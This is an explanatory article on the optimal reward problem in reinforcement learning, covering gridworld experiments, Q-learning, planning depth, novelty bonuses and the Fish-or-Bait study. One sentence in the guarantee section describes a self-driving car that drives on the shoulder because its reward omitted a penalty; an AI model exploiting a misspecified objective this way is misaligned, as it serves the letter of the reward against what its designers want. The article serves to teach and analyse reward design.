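# The optimal reward problem: why bounded agents can do better with rewards their designer does not share

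## Rewards, planning and two kinds of curiosity

The optimal reward problem belongs to reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program improves its behaviour by trial and error, guided by a numerical score called a reward. The problem is which reward a designer should give an agent (a program or robot that acts in some environment). The designer's reward measures how well the agent does what the designer wants, and the agent's reward is the score the agent tries to maximise. In papers that began to appear in 2009, Satinder Singh, Richard Lewis, Andrew Barto and Jonathan Sorg argued that using the same score for both, though the obvious choice, is often a mistake. An agent with limits on its planning, memory or time may do better by the designer's measure if it also collects reward for other things, such as going to places it has not visited recently.

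The optimal reward problem also matters outside engineering. People and animals explore, play and pry even when they seem to gain nothing useful from it. If natural selection counts as a kind of designer, the same argument may explain why.

### A bird, three corridors and a worm

Sorg, Singh and Lewis (2010), in *Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness*, used a simulated world small enough to illustrate all the basic terms. A bird lives on a three-by-three grid. Each row is a corridor with a dead end on the right, and walls separate the rows except in the left-hand column, where the bird can cross between them. A worm sits at the dead end of one corridor. When the bird eats it, the bird is full for one time step, and a new worm appears at the end of one of the other two corridors, chosen at random.

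A *state* describes the present situation in enough detail to determine the odds of what comes next. Here it consists of the bird's square, the worm's square, and whether the bird is hungry. An *action* is anything the bird can do in one time step: move north, south, east or west, or eat. A *policy* is a rule that picks an action for each state. A *reward function* assigns a number to each state, or to each pair of state and action. Here it is 1 when the bird has just eaten and 0 otherwise. When the state and action alone determine the odds of the next state, the set-up is called a Markov decision process. Sutton and Barto (2018) cover these ideas at length in *Reinforcement Learning*, the field's standard textbook.

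The bird's aim is to maximise its *return*, the total reward it collects over time. Usually the total is a discounted one, in which later rewards count for less:

return = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

Here r₀ is the reward for the first action, r₁ for the second, and so on. The *discount factor* γ is a number between 0 and 1. Suppose, for simplicity, that the bird gets the point as it eats the worm. The bird is at the dead end of the top corridor and the worm is at the dead end of the bottom one. The bird must move two squares left, two down and two right, and then eat, so the point comes with its seventh action. With γ at 0.99, the setting Sorg and colleagues used, the worm counts for 0.99⁶, or about 0.94. With γ at 0.5, it would count for less than 0.02. Under a heavy discount, a distant worm counts for almost nothing to the bird, but a designer who wants many worms eaten cares about it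 just as much.

A *value function* gives the return the bird can expect from each state if it follows a given policy. It is easy to confuse with the reward function. The square next to the worm brings no reward, but its value is high because reward is close.

How does the bird come by these values? One way is *Q-learning*, which Christopher Watkins introduced in 1989. The bird keeps an estimate Q(s, a) of the discounted return it can expect if it takes action a in state s and acts as well as it can afterwards. After each step it adjusts the estimate:

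Q(s, a) ← (1 − α) Q(s, a) + α [r + γ max Q(s′, b)]

Here r is the reward just received, s′ is the new state, the maximum is over the actions b available there, and the learning rate α sets how far one experience shifts the estimate. If all estimates start at zero and α is 0.1, the estimate for eating at the worm's square rises to 0.1 when the bird first happens on the worm and eats it. The next time the bird steps onto that square with the worm present, the estimate for that step rises to 0.1 × 0.99 × 0.1, or roughly 0.01. With more experience, the estimates for steps farther from the worm rise too, one square at a time. With unlimited experience all the estimates converge to the correct values, but a short-lived bird may die well before then.

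The other way is to plan, which requires a *learned model*, a set of estimates of what each action leads to. Sorg and colleagues had their agents build this model by counting. If the bird has taken action a in state s on n occasions, and reached s′ on m of them, the estimated probability of reaching s′ is m/n. For example, if the bird has eaten twenty times in the top corridor, and the next worm turned up in the middle corridor eleven of those times, the estimated probability of that is 0.55. For an action that the bird has never tried in a given state, the initial estimate is that nothing will change, which gives a planner no particular reason to try it.

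*Planning depth* is the number of steps the bird looks ahead in its model. The value of an action at depth d is

Q_d(s, a) = Σ T(s′ | s, a) [R(s, a, s′) + γ max Q_{d−1}(s′, a′)], with Q₀ = 0.

T is the model's probability of landing in s′, R is the reward, and the sum runs over the possible next states. An action's value is the immediate reward plus the discounted value of the best next move, calculated with one less step of look-ahead, averaged over the states the action might lead to. At depth 0 every action scores zero and the bird moves at random. At depth 1 it will eat a worm it is standing on, but it can plan no further. At depth 3, from the far end of the wrong corridor, every path it can examine adds up to zero, so it again moves at random, even though it can see the worm and may have a perfect model of the corridors. In the original version the point counts one step after the meal,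 and the longest look-ahead any state requires is eight steps. A bird that cannot look that far ahead is a *bounded agent*, one whose planning, memory, model, learning rule or lifetime keeps it from the best possible behaviour.

### Where the reward signal comes from

In ordinary speech the reward is the worm, but in the formulas above it is the number 1. Barto (2012), in *Intrinsic Motivation and Reinforcement Learning*, borrows the neurophysiologist Wolfram Schultz's distinction between rewards, which are the objects or events that bring us back for more, and reward signals, which are produced by reward neurons in the brain. A reward in reinforcement learning is strictly a reward signal. Barto adds that the theory's "agent" corresponds only to whatever part of the animal handles learning from reward, and the "environment" is everything else, including the rest of the animal's body and brain.

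In reinforcement learning, the *critic* is the mechanism that turns states into reward signals. Singh, Barto and Chentanez (2004) pointed out in *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning* that an animal's critic is in its head, although diagrams usually place the critic in the environment, as if an animal received its reward signals from the world. The worm, a pat or a word of praise is a stimulus like any other until the nervous system converts it into a reward signal.

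Psychologists distinguish extrinsic motivation, doing something for a specific rewarding outcome, from intrinsic motivation, doing it because it is interesting or enjoyable in itself. It is tempting to say that extrinsic rewards come from outside the organism and intrinsic ones from inside. That can't be right if every reward signal arises inside. Nor does it help to ask where the information behind the signal came from, as Singh, Lewis and colleagues (2010), in their own *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, observed. A monkey that enjoys a mechanical puzzle is responding to an object out in the world, and the pull of food depends on how full the animal already is. (The papers on optimal rewards nevertheless call the agent's reward its "internal reward". They mean the reward that the designer puts into the agent, whether it pays for worms or for wandering.)

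The distinction between primary and secondary rewards looks more promising. An organism responds to a *primary* reward, such as food when it is hungry or relief from pain, without having to learn to. A *secondary* reward becomes rewarding because it predicts a primary one. If a rustle always precedes a worm, a bird will learn to work for the rustle. Value functions play a similar role in reinforcement learning, where a rise in predicted return can itself act as a reward. So perhaps curiosity is secondary, a taste that animals acquire because looking around has so often led to food.

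### Curiosity as a means and as an end

*Instrumental curiosity* is seeking information only because it helps to reach some other goal. *Terminal curiosity* is valuing novelty or knowledge for its own sake. A bird is instrumentally curious if it looks down a corridor because a worm it cannot see might be there. It is terminally curious if it looks because it has not been there for a while, and would do so even with a worm in plain view elsewhere. Terminal curiosity has its own term in the agent's reward function, whereas the benefit of looking out of instrumental curiosity appears only in the value function or the plan.

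The psychologist Daniel Berlyne drew a similar contrast in *Curiosidad y exploracion* (1970), the Spanish version of a 1966 article. He describes an animal that finds its prey by sniffing along a trail, and contrasts this with the many occasions on which organisms eagerly pursue sights and sounds but make no practical use of them. His laboratory tried to produce the second kind of behavior by showing people a blurred picture that they had nothing to gain from identifying, and letting them press a key to replace it. In preliminary results, a sharp version of the same picture worked better as a reward than a sharper picture of something else.

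For much of the twentieth century, the leading theory of motivation had little room for curiosity as a motive in its own right. In the 1940s and early 1950s, Clark Hull held that all behaviour springs from primary drives, such as hunger, thirst, sex and the avoidance of pain, or from drives learned from these. Bodily deficits create the primary drives. Whatever reduces a drive reinforces the behaviour that came before it, and whatever regularly accompanies the reduction becomes a secondary reward. On this view, an animal explores because exploring has accompanied eating, drinking or escape in the past. The theory suited engineers, who still build robots that monitor their fuel level and treat refuelling as a reward.

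Robert Woodworth, an American psychologist who took the word "drive" from machinery, dissented even before Hull. In 1918 he described exploration as part of our "native equipment" (Ryan, Bradshaw and Deci, 2019). Harry Harlow reported in 1950 that rhesus monkeys would work for hours at complicated mechanical puzzles without the prospect of food or any other prize. In other experiments, hungry rats under some conditions explored an unfamiliar space before they ate, rats endured the pain of crossing an electrified grid to reach somewhere new, and monkeys pressed a bar for the chance to look out of a window.

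These findings alone don't refute Hull. A defender can reply that the rat on the grid learned long ago that new places tend to hold food, and that the learned attraction is simply strong. Barto describes two observations that are harder to explain this way. Children begin to explore very soon after birth, when they have had little chance to learn that exploring leads to food or comfort. Also, a secondary reward fades unless the animal keeps encountering it together with the primary reward it predicts, yet the opportunity to explore stays attractive without being paired with a primary reward again. Berlyne drew on evidence of this sort when he concluded that exploration looked less and less like a derivative of hunger, thirst, sex or pain.

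Some theorists responded by adding drives to the list, such as curiosity and manipulation. Robert White objected in 1959 that this stretched the idea of a drive too far. Exploration does not correct a bodily deficit, and it tapers off without a moment of satisfaction like that of a meal. A rise in the urge to explore can also be rewarding, as when an exploring animal seeks more novelty. White preferred to speak of a general motive towards competence, meaning the ability to deal effectively with the environment. For the argument about rewards, the motive's name matters less than its status as a primary reward.

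Singh and his co-authors note in their 2010 article that nobody doubted that cautious exploration helps animals forage and escape. The dispute was over whether each animal learns to like exploring because it has benefited from it in its own lifetime, or likes it innately. Curiosity is terminal if the animal does not need to expect any use from exploring. Terminal curiosity can still be useful, and may exist only because it was useful to the animal's ancestors.

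### Building curiosity in

Engineers can write curiosity directly into the reward function. According to Barto, Singh and Lewis, this kind of work in reinforcement learning began in the early 1990s with Jürgen Schmidhuber, who devised ways to give learning programs something like curiosity. His central point in 1991, as Barto quotes it, was that the machinery for ordinary goal-directed learning can also serve curiosity and boredom, with only an added mechanism to generate the signal. A learning rule such as Q-learning works the same way whether the reward r represents a worm or a surprise.

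Singh, Barto and Chentanez built one such mechanism in 2004. Their agent had a simulated eye and hand in a playroom with a light switch, a ball, a bell, blocks that turned music on and off, and a toy monkey. Whenever the light or sound changed, the agent received extra reward in proportion to 1 − p, where p was the probability its own model had given to that event. Switching on the light earned a large reward at first. As the model improved, the reward shrank, and the agent moved on to harder tasks, storing each as a reusable skill. Making the monkey cry out took fourteen steps in the right order, and an agent with the extra reward learned to do it much more easily than one rewarded only when the monkey cried out. Much of this advantage came from the stored skills, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the extra reward. The researchers had also decided in advance that changes in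 light and sound were the interesting events.

The optimal reward problem begins with that last choice. Reinforcement learning takes a reward function as given and requires only that its values be bounded, wherever it comes from. Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009), in *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, considered this a strength, because it makes the theory so general, but also a weakness. Earlier schemes for artificial curiosity, including one that Singh and Barto had helped to build, did not explain where their added rewards came from. A year later, Sorg and colleagues asked, "Should the artificial agent's goals be the same as the agent designer's goals?" and remarked that researchers seldom ask this. The bird's designer wants it to eat worms. She can reward it only for eating them, or she can also give it a small reward for entering any corridor it has not visited lately, though she does not care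 which corridors it visits. She needs to know which choice will lead the bird to eat more worms.

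## The optimal reward problem and what it guarantees

The bird's designer could settle the question by trial. She would build two birds, one rewarded only for worms and one also rewarded for novelty, let each live many lifetimes, and count the worms. If the first averaged 40 worms a lifetime and the second 60, she would keep the second. The optimal reward problem generalizes this comparison to any designer, any agent and any set of candidate rewards.

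### The definition

In his doctoral thesis, *The Optimal Reward Problem*, Sorg (2011) defines the problem in terms of an environment, an agent, a standard of success and a set of candidate reward functions.

The environment, M, takes in actions and returns observations. A *history*, h, is the complete record of what the agent observed and did, in order. The agent, G(R), is a rule that takes the history so far and assigns a probability to each possible next action. R is the agent's reward, one of the settings the designer can choose. When G(R) acts in M, it produces a history, which usually differs each time because both the agent and the environment can behave randomly.

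The designer's return, U(h), grades a history by the designer's standards, for example by adding up the worms. The search set, 𝓡, holds the rewards she is willing to consider. The average grade to which a reward R leads is

J(R) = E[ U(h) | h ~ M⟨G(R)⟩ ]

E stands for the expected value, and the part after the bar means that the histories come from letting G(R) act in M. The optimal reward is then

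R* = arg max J(R), over all R in 𝓡.

"Arg max" means the choice that produces the maximum. In the example, the maximum is 60 worms, and the arg max is the reward that includes novelty.

The agent's reward enters the formula only through the agent's behaviour. If the second bird collects a thousand points for visiting corridors, none of them count towards U(h), but they change where the bird goes and so how many worms it eats.

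The agent and its designer may also add up rewards differently. The bird discounts later worms, while its designer may count all worms equally. Sorg notes that this mismatch is common in practice. Q-learning needs a discount factor to converge in many environments, but researchers who use it often evaluate their agents by an undiscounted total. So even if a designer gives the agent her own reward unchanged, the agent may pursue something slightly different from what she wants.

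The practical reason for limiting the search to a set 𝓡 is that there are far too many functions from histories to numbers to try them all. But the choice of set also affects what the answer means. Suppose the designer has a particular policy in mind. She can give the agent 0 whenever it takes the action that the policy prescribes and −1 whenever it does anything else. Any agent that looks even one step ahead will then follow the policy, whatever it believes about the world. This reward specifies every action, while a bare goal ("1 for a worm, 0 otherwise") leaves the agent to work out how to achieve it. Many rewards fall between these two, and Sorg regards this range as an advantage of designing through rewards. Because the choice of set determines which of these rewards are considered, a finding about "the optimal reward" is always about the best member of a particular set.

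### Two searches, one inside the other

Singh and colleagues formulated the problem with evolution as the designer. Fitness replaces U(h) and is averaged over a range of possible environments as well as over chance events within each one. Sorg's version has a single environment, but he points out that the two versions are equivalent, because a single environment that begins with a random draw can represent the whole range.

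The version with many worlds makes it easier to see that there are two searches. To test a candidate reward, the experimenter draws a world at random, starts a new agent with no experience, lets it live one lifetime with that reward, and records its fitness. She repeats this many times, averages the results, and moves on to the next candidate. This outer search for a good reward spans many lifetimes. Within each lifetime, the agent searches for a policy that earns as much of its given reward as possible, and it never needs to know what the outer search is measuring.

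Singh and colleagues proposed that the two searches pick up different kinds of regularity. Suppose worms are food in every world, but lie in different places. The outer search can build the value of worms into the reward, but each agent must learn where they are. The agent's own limitations, such as a short look-ahead or poor memory, also stay the same from world to world. A reward that suits these limitations will therefore tend to do well in the outer search, even if it favors things that have no fitness value of their own.

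### The guarantee

Let R_O be the designer's reward (the O is for "objective", the papers' word for it). If R_O is in the search set, the optimal reward does at least as well by the designer's measure. The proof takes two lines:

1. By definition, J(R*) ≥ J(R) for every R in 𝓡.
2. R_O is in 𝓡, so J(R*) ≥ J(R_O).

The inequality holds however the agent works, whether by learning, planning or some other method. It holds even if the agent ignores its reward altogether, because the two sides are then equal.

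The guarantee depends on finding the true maximum. A designer who estimates J from a few lifetimes may choose a reward that scored well by chance. The guarantee also applies only to the agent and the environment (or range of environments) used in the search. If she later doubles the bird's look-ahead, the reward that was best before may now be worse than rewarding worms alone.

The designer must also know what she wants and be able to measure it. Sorg gives the example of a self-driving car whose designer rewards it for arriving and punishes it for crashing, then discovers that it drives on the shoulder because she included no penalty for doing so. The mistake is in R_O itself, so no search that uses R_O to evaluate rewards will correct it.

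This condition matters for current work in which large language models write reward functions as program code. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) traces that work to the earlier evolutionary and gradient-based searches. *Eureka* (2023) takes its definition of the "reward design problem" from Singh's 2010 article, and *MLREF* (2026) writes its aim as the same arg max. But *Automated Reward Design for Gran Turismo* (2025) assumes that the designer's measure is unavailable during the search, because success at a task can be too vague or complex to quantify. J(R*) and J(R_O) then can't be compared during the search, so the two-line proof doesn't guarantee that the chosen reward does at least as well as R_O.

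An obvious complaint about the guarantee is that it is true by definition, since the best of several options is at least as good as any one of them. One could prove in the same way that an optimally coloured bird eats at least as many worms as a brown one, provided brown is among the colours the designer tries. Singh and colleagues themselves say that the result holds "by definition".

The complaint is correct, and it leaves three questions that only experiments or further theory can answer: when the optimal reward is strictly better than the designer's own, how much better it is, and which rewards do best. Changing a simulated bird's colour would make no difference, and it isn't obvious in advance that changing its reward would make any. Sorg observes that an agent that is bad at maximising the designer's return will generally be bad at maximising other returns too. A bird that can't plan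 its way to a distant worm might be just as incapable of planning its way to an unvisited corridor. A different reward can help only if this agent can pursue it competently and gets worms by doing so.

In *Strong Mitigation*, Bratman, Singh and colleagues (2012) define weak mitigation as J(R*) being strictly greater than J(R_O). This requires only that a better reward exists, however much computation it takes to find. Strong mitigation requires that the designer still does better when the search for that reward uses part of the same computing budget.

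### Six agents

A designer who wants more worms can change the bird's reward or its other settings, such as the learning rate, the planning depth and the choice of learning method. Sorg and colleagues write θ for all the settings other than the reward, and they compare six agents to distinguish the two kinds of change.

| | Settings the designer usually favours | Best settings within her limits | Best settings with no limits |
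|---|---|---|---|
| **Designer's reward** | A | B | C |
| **Best reward in the search set** | D | E | F |

Agent A is an ordinary reinforcement learning agent. It might be a bird that looks three steps ahead because its designer usually builds them that way. B has the best settings that the designer's computer can run, and C has the best possible settings. D is the same bird as A, but with the best reward for it. For E and F, the designer chooses the reward and the settings together.

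In all six cases she judges the agent by the designer's return. Writing ≤ for "does no better than", the ordering is

A ≤ B ≤ C ≤ F,  A ≤ D ≤ E ≤ F,  and B ≤ E.

Each step follows from the same reasoning as the guarantee, since moving right or down the table keeps every choice the designer had and may add more. B and D have no fixed order, because tuning the bird's settings may help more or less than changing its reward.

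The loss a bound causes is the difference between C and B. Mitigation is the part of this loss that a better reward recovers, which is the difference between E and B. Sorg and colleagues claim that B < E ≤ C for many environments and many kinds of bound. They don't test this directly, since finding the best settings is usually intractable. Their experiments compare D with A instead, which is a close substitute only if A's settings are good. If A's settings are poor, D may outperform A by correcting mistakes that better tuning would have corrected anyway.

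E is also not the best agent the designer's computer could run. In 1995 Stuart Russell and Devika Subramanian defined a bounded-optimal agent as the best program that a given machine can execute, whether or not the program pursues a reward. Sorg concedes that this agent does at least as well as E, because the designer chooses it from a larger set. But he argues that considering only agents that pursue a reward doesn't reduce performance if the search set of rewards is rich enough. For any policy, some reward makes a simple planning agent follow it, much like the list of orders above. The existence of such rewards does not show whether changing an agent's goal is a better use of effort than improving the agent directly.

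### What an unbounded agent would gain

Sorg and colleagues end their discussion of the six agents by conjecturing that "there is no performance difference between E and F". They reason that an unbounded agent can already maximise the designer's return, so a different reward cannot increase it.

The reason applies to C and F, the two unbounded agents with and without the designer's reward, but not to E and F. E is a bounded agent, and if it always equalled F, a good reward would always make up for all the performance lost to the bound. That is a far stronger claim than the "mitigate" of the title, and in the paper's own experiments some bounded agents remain well short of the unbounded one even with the best reward the search found. The inequality E ≤ C also requires C and F to be equal, because the ordering alone guarantees only that E ≤ F.

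Sorg's thesis confirms that the letters were a slip. In it, he drops the table's first column, relabels the remaining agents A to D, and writes that B and D (the paper's C and F) do not differ in performance.

He states this as a fact in the thesis, and it does seem to follow from the definitions. The designer picks C from all possible rules for turning histories into actions. F is also such a rule, whatever its reward, so she could have given C the same behaviour. C therefore does at least as well as F. The ordering already puts F at or above C, so the two do equally well.

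An unbounded bird may still not know which of several possible worlds it is in. It follows the rule that earns the most worms on average across those worlds, so it explores when the chance of finding more worms is worth the time, and otherwise eats. This makes it a Bayes-optimal agent, one that plans over how its own beliefs will change. Its curiosity is entirely instrumental, and it already explores exactly as much as its goal warrants, so adding terminal curiosity to its reward could not increase its average worm count.

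Sorg and colleagues conclude that rewards have less opportunity to help as the range of available agents expands. The proof covers only agents without limits, so it does not establish that every improvement in an agent shrinks the gain. A bird that cannot look ahead moves at random under any reward, so a new reward does not help it. If a bird with limited look-ahead does benefit, the gain must rise before it falls as look-ahead increases. Their experiments on planning depth test this pattern.

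### Fish or bait

Under the guarantee, the best reward may be only a slight variation on the designer's own. Sorg's Fish-or-Bait experiment, which he took from his work with Singh, Lewis and Barto, shows how much the two rewards can differ. The agent's main limitation in that experiment is the length of its life.

The world is a six-by-six grid with barriers. The top right corner has an endless supply of worms, and the bottom right has an endless supply of fish. The agent can move in four directions, pick up a worm or eat. At the worm corner, it can eat a worm or pick one up, but it can carry only one at a time. At the fish corner, it can eat a fish only if it has brought a worm for bait. If it tries to eat anywhere else while carrying a worm, it eats the worm.

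The designer's reward is 0.04 for a worm and 1.0 for a fish, so she values one fish as much as 25 worms. Her return is the sum of these rewards over a fixed number of time steps, the *horizon*. Sorg repeated the experiment with horizons from 1,000 to 50,000 steps, in increments of 1,000.

Eating worms is easy to learn because the agent only has to find the corner and stay there. Fishing requires the agent to find the worms, pick one up, carry it around the barriers without eating it, eat a fish and go back for another worm. The agent is a Q-learner of the kind described earlier, with γ = 0.99 and α = 0.1. It acts at random on one step in ten and otherwise takes the action with the highest estimated value.

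The search set contains every reward that gives one number for eating a fish, one for eating a worm and one for all other times, each between −1 and 1. Sorg tried 39 values for each number, which makes 59,319 combinations.

Sorg also tuned the designer's reward before comparing it with the optimal reward. For each horizon, he added a constant c to all three numbers, choosing the c that worked best. Adding a constant leaves the designer's ranking of histories unchanged, since every history of a given length gains or loses the same total, but it can change how the agent learns. With γ at 0.99, adding c to every reward shifts the true values by 100c, while the agent's estimates still start at zero. If c is −0.05, a life without food is worth −5, so anything the agent hasn't tried looks better than that, and the agent explores more.

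The agent did better with the optimal reward than with the designer's reward at every horizon, though only slightly better at horizons up to 25,000 steps, where the optimal reward led it to get almost all its return from worms. At a horizon of 26,000 steps the best strategy changed abruptly, and from that horizon up the agent got almost all its return from fish. With the designer's reward, the agent did not switch to fish until the horizon reached 40,000 steps. At longer horizons, the agent with the optimal reward stayed about 450 points ahead.

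The agent needs about 12,000 steps to learn to fish, and a rough calculation connects this to the other figures. Suppose a worm-eater earns 0.04 per step from the beginning, while a fisher earns nothing for 12,000 steps and then a steady rate f. If they draw level at 26,000 steps, then

f × 14,000 = 0.04 × 26,000,

so f is about 0.074, or one fish every thirteen or fourteen steps. For an agent that finds fishing worthwhile only at 40,000 steps, the same calculation gives a learning time of about 18,500 steps. It would start fishing some 6,500 steps later, and would miss about 480 fish. That is close to the lead that Sorg measured. It seems, then, that the optimal reward doesn't produce a better fisher in the long run, only an earlier one. A fixed lead of 450 points also becomes a smaller and smaller share of the total as lives get longer, which is what one would expect if the limit that the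 reward makes up for is a short life.

The rewards that won are stranger than the results they produced:

| Horizon | Best reward for eating a worm | Best reward for eating a fish |
|---|---|---|
| Up to about 12,000 steps | Small and positive | None |
| 12,000 to 25,000 steps | Strongly positive | Strongly negative |
| 26,000 steps and above | Strongly negative | Strongly positive |

In the middle range, the best reward the designer can give her agent is positive for worms and negative for fish, even though she values a fish as much as 25 worms. A life of 20,000 steps is long enough to learn to fish, but too short to make up for the time spent learning. On the rough figures above, a worm-eater would finish with 800 points and a fisher with fewer than 600. An agent rewarded for its first lucky catch might spend thousands of steps learning to repeat it and then run out of time, which the penalty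 on fish prevents.

The designer still prefers a history full of fish to one full of worms. But this agent cannot produce a history full of fish in 20,000 steps, and a reward has to be judged by the histories it actually brings about.

Above 26,000 steps the penalty moves to the worms, although the designer gives them a small positive value. An agent rewarded for eating worms tends to settle in the worm corner, or eat its bait on the way to the fish. The negative reward keeps it from these distractions while it learns. A milder penalty helps even with the designer's reward. At about 40,000 steps, the best constant c changes that reward's value for a worm from slightly positive to slightly negative, and keeps the value of a fish well above that of a worm.

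The best reward also depends on the details of the agent, even when the designer's preferences and the grid stay the same. When Sorg raised the share of random actions, the horizon at which fishing became worthwhile rose too. If one action in ten is random and the agent has six to choose from, it tries to eat by accident about once in sixty steps. With half its actions random, it does so about once in twelve, and will very likely eat the worm on the way to the fish.

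This establishes only weak mitigation. Sorg had to simulate tens of thousands of candidate rewards, each over many lifetimes, to find one for an agent that lives at most 50,000 steps. With a fraction of that computing time, the designer could have trained a single agent until it fished well, then copied its value estimates into every new agent. The copies would have worked perfectly because the grid never changes. Designing a special reward is easier to justify when each agent faces a different world, because old value estimates would then mislead the agent while the reward would still apply.

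## Novelty rewards for agents that plan too briefly or remember too little

In Fish-or-Bait the agent was mainly limited by time, and a better reward mattered less as its life got longer. Sorg and colleagues used the three-corridor world to look for losses that would remain however long the agent lived. They gave each bird a permanent defect, either a short look-ahead or a poor memory. They measured its average number of worms per step over a very long run, so that slow learning would hardly affect its score.

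Whatever its reward, the bird can eat at most about 0.158 worms per step on average. A trip between the top and bottom corridors takes seven steps, including the one spent eating, and a trip between neighbouring corridors takes six. Each new worm is equally likely to be at either of the other two dead ends, so on average one trip in three takes seven steps. A bird that always walks straight to the worm therefore needs an average of 6⅓ steps per worm.

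### A bonus for neglected actions

Sorg and colleagues wanted the bird to search methodically, not at random, when the worm lies beyond its look-ahead, so they considered rewards of this form:

R(s, a) = β₁ × (1 if the bird has just eaten, otherwise 0) + β₂ × (1 − 1/c)

Here c is the number of time steps since the bird last took action a in state s. The term 1 − 1/c is the *inverse-recency bonus*, an exploration bonus that grows with c. If the bird walked into a wall one step ago and is about to do so again, c is 1 and the bonus is 0. The bonus rises to 0.5 at c = 2 and 0.9 at c = 10, but only to 0.99 at c = 100, so it separates recent actions from older ones but barely distinguishes among the older ones.

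The designer chooses the weights β₁ and β₂. Setting them to 1 and 0 gives back her own reward, so the guarantee in the previous section applies. Doubling both weights doesn't change which plans the bird prefers, so the designer only has to search over their signs and ratio. Sorg and colleagues tested candidate weights in simulated lives of 10,000 steps. They then measured the winner over 200,000 steps and averaged the results of 200 runs.

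The bird plans as if every bonus will stay at its present value. If it considers walking into a wall three times in a row, it counts the bonus for that action three times, although the first bump would use it up. But the bird updates c and makes a new plan after every step, so it doesn't follow such a plan for long. This shortcut reduces the computation needed for planning, because the planner doesn't have to work out how its own future actions will change the reward.

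For these tests, Sorg and colleagues built a grid in which a short look-ahead or a poor memory seriously hurts the agent's performance, and they chose a bonus that they expected to fix this. Only one of the five experiments in their paper, in which a two-jointed arm has to swing its tip above a line, uses a task that someone else devised. So the corridor results show that a novelty reward can make up for an agent's limits, but they are little evidence of how often it will.

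### Sutton's changing mazes

The idea of rewarding neglected actions was already twenty years old. In 1990, Sutton, in *Integrated Modeling and Control Based on Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Programming*, described a family of programs called Dyna, which learn a model of the world and practise on it. In the experiments with changing mazes, the programs took ten imagined steps for each real one. One of them, Dyna-Q+, used Q-learning with a bonus of

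ε√n

added to the ordinary reward, where n is the number of steps since the program last tried the action in that state, and ε sets the size of the bonus. Unlike 1 − 1/c, this bonus keeps growing. An action neglected for 10,000 steps earns ten times as much as one neglected for 100, so sooner or later it will outweigh any fixed reward. The imagined practice also spreads the bonus backwards through the maze, in the way that Q-learning spreads the value of a worm, and a neglected corner can attract the program from some distance.

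Sutton tested the bonus in two mazes that changed without warning. In the first, he blocked a short route to the goal after 1,000 steps and opened a longer one. Dyna-Q+ found the new route after about 800 steps, and so did the same program without the bonus. The program doesn't need the bonus to detect a blocked path, because it walks into the barrier and its model changes.

For the first 3,000 steps in the second maze, only a long route was available. Sutton then opened a shortcut and left the long route as it was. A program that kept to the long route met no new obstacle that would force it to look for another, and only Dyna-Q+ found the shortcut.

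However, during the first 3,000 steps, when there was no shortcut to find, Dyna-Q+ collected reward at a slightly lower rate than the program without the bonus, because it kept going back to check actions it already knew to be poor. Sutton expected it to collect less reward in the long run in any maze that never changed. He suggested that a separate learning process could adjust ε to suit how changeable the world is. The size of the bonus would then be optimised by its results, which is close to what the search for an optimal reward does.

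In Sutton's mazes, the bonus protected the program against changes in the rules, but the rules of the corridor world never change. A bird that can see the worm and plan far enough ahead gains nothing from checking old corridors. If the bonus helps there, it must be making up for the bird's inability to see the worm or to plan that far.

### When the worm is too far ahead

In the first corridor experiment, the bird can always see the worm but may plan fewer than eight steps ahead, the number the longest trip requires. Sorg and colleagues tried every planning depth from 0 to 9 and searched for the best pair of weights for each.

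The layout of the grid determines how much time a bird with only the designer's reward loses for each step missing from its look-ahead. A bird with a good model and a look-ahead of seven can plan every trip except the one between the top and bottom corridors. On that trip, it must take one step out of the dead end before it can plan the rest. Only one of its five actions takes that step, and the other four leave it where it is. If it chooses at random, it needs five attempts on average and so wastes four.

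With a look-ahead of six, the bird has to take two steps at random on the longest trips. Halfway along the corridor it is as likely to turn back as to go on, and the two steps take fifteen on average. It also wastes four steps on each of the shorter trips. The same calculation for a look-ahead of five completes this table, which is arithmetic from the layout and not a set of measurements:

| Look-ahead | Average steps per worm | Worms per step |
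|---|---|---|
| 8 or more | 6.3 | 0.158 |
| 7 | 7.7 | 0.130 |
| 6 | 13.3 | 0.075 |
| 5 | 24 | 0.042 |

Losing three steps of look-ahead costs the bird almost three-quarters of its worms.

The bonus helps because it discourages the bird from repeating a useless action. In a dead end, only one of the bird's five actions gets it out. If it tries them in random order without repeats, it gets out on the third attempt on average, compared with the fifth if it chooses at random each time. After the bird gets out, the bonus also makes it less likely to go back and forth over the same squares.

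Sorg and colleagues' curve has the shape we expected from the previous section. The best reward gained nothing at depths 0, 8 and 9, and gained most in between. At some depths, the bird with the best reward did at least as well as a bird with the designer's reward that could look two steps further ahead.

The table helps explain why the gain shrinks towards the right of the curve. At depth 7 a perfect reward could add at most 0.028 worms per step, because the bird already eats 0.130 of a possible 0.158. At depth 6 it could add up to 0.083. At the shortest depths there is far more to gain, but the bird is less able to get it, because it may not notice a worm until it is almost on top of it and can't plan a route to a neglected part of the grid.

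How much computation a designer saves by cutting two steps of look-ahead depends on how the agent plans. With five actions to choose from, a planner that examines every sequence of actions separately has 25 times as many to examine if it looks two steps further. But the corridor world has so few states that a planner can update the values of all of them in one sweep, and each further step of look-ahead then takes only one more sweep. Sorg notes that this method can be more efficient when there are few states. In this world, then, it would be simpler to let the bird plan eight steps ahead than to find the right bonus, which requires the designer to simulate many lives. The saving would matter more in a world with too many states to sweep.

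### When the bird cannot see the worm

In the second experiment, Sorg and colleagues gave the bird unlimited look-ahead and took away most of its information. It observes only its own square, whether it is hungry, and whether there is a worm on that square. Its description of the present situation also leaves out which dead ends it has checked since its last meal, although the worm cannot be in any of them.

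The bird still learns its model by counting and treats each observation as if it were a complete state, which it isn't here. Walking into an empty dead end for the first time since a meal is different from walking into it for the tenth time, but the two look the same to the bird.

Singh and colleagues describe the same experiment in their 2010 article, with the same best weights but much shorter lives. The two sets of figures are averages over different periods:

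| Agent | Worms per step, over 200,000 steps (Sorg and colleagues) | Worms in a life of 10,000 steps (Singh and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|
| Designer's reward | 0.0000086 | 1.086 |
| Random action | 0.0060 | 60.51 |
| Best reward found | 0.0745 | 408.70 |
| Belief-tracking agent | 0.1153 | Not reported |

Converting one column into the other would be a mistake, because the bird spends a larger share of a 10,000-step life learning its way around than it would of a longer one.

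In the strangest result (first row), a bird rewarded only for eating worms, with no limit on how far ahead it can plan, eats far fewer worms than one that moves at random. On the longer runs it averages fewer than two worms in 200,000 steps.

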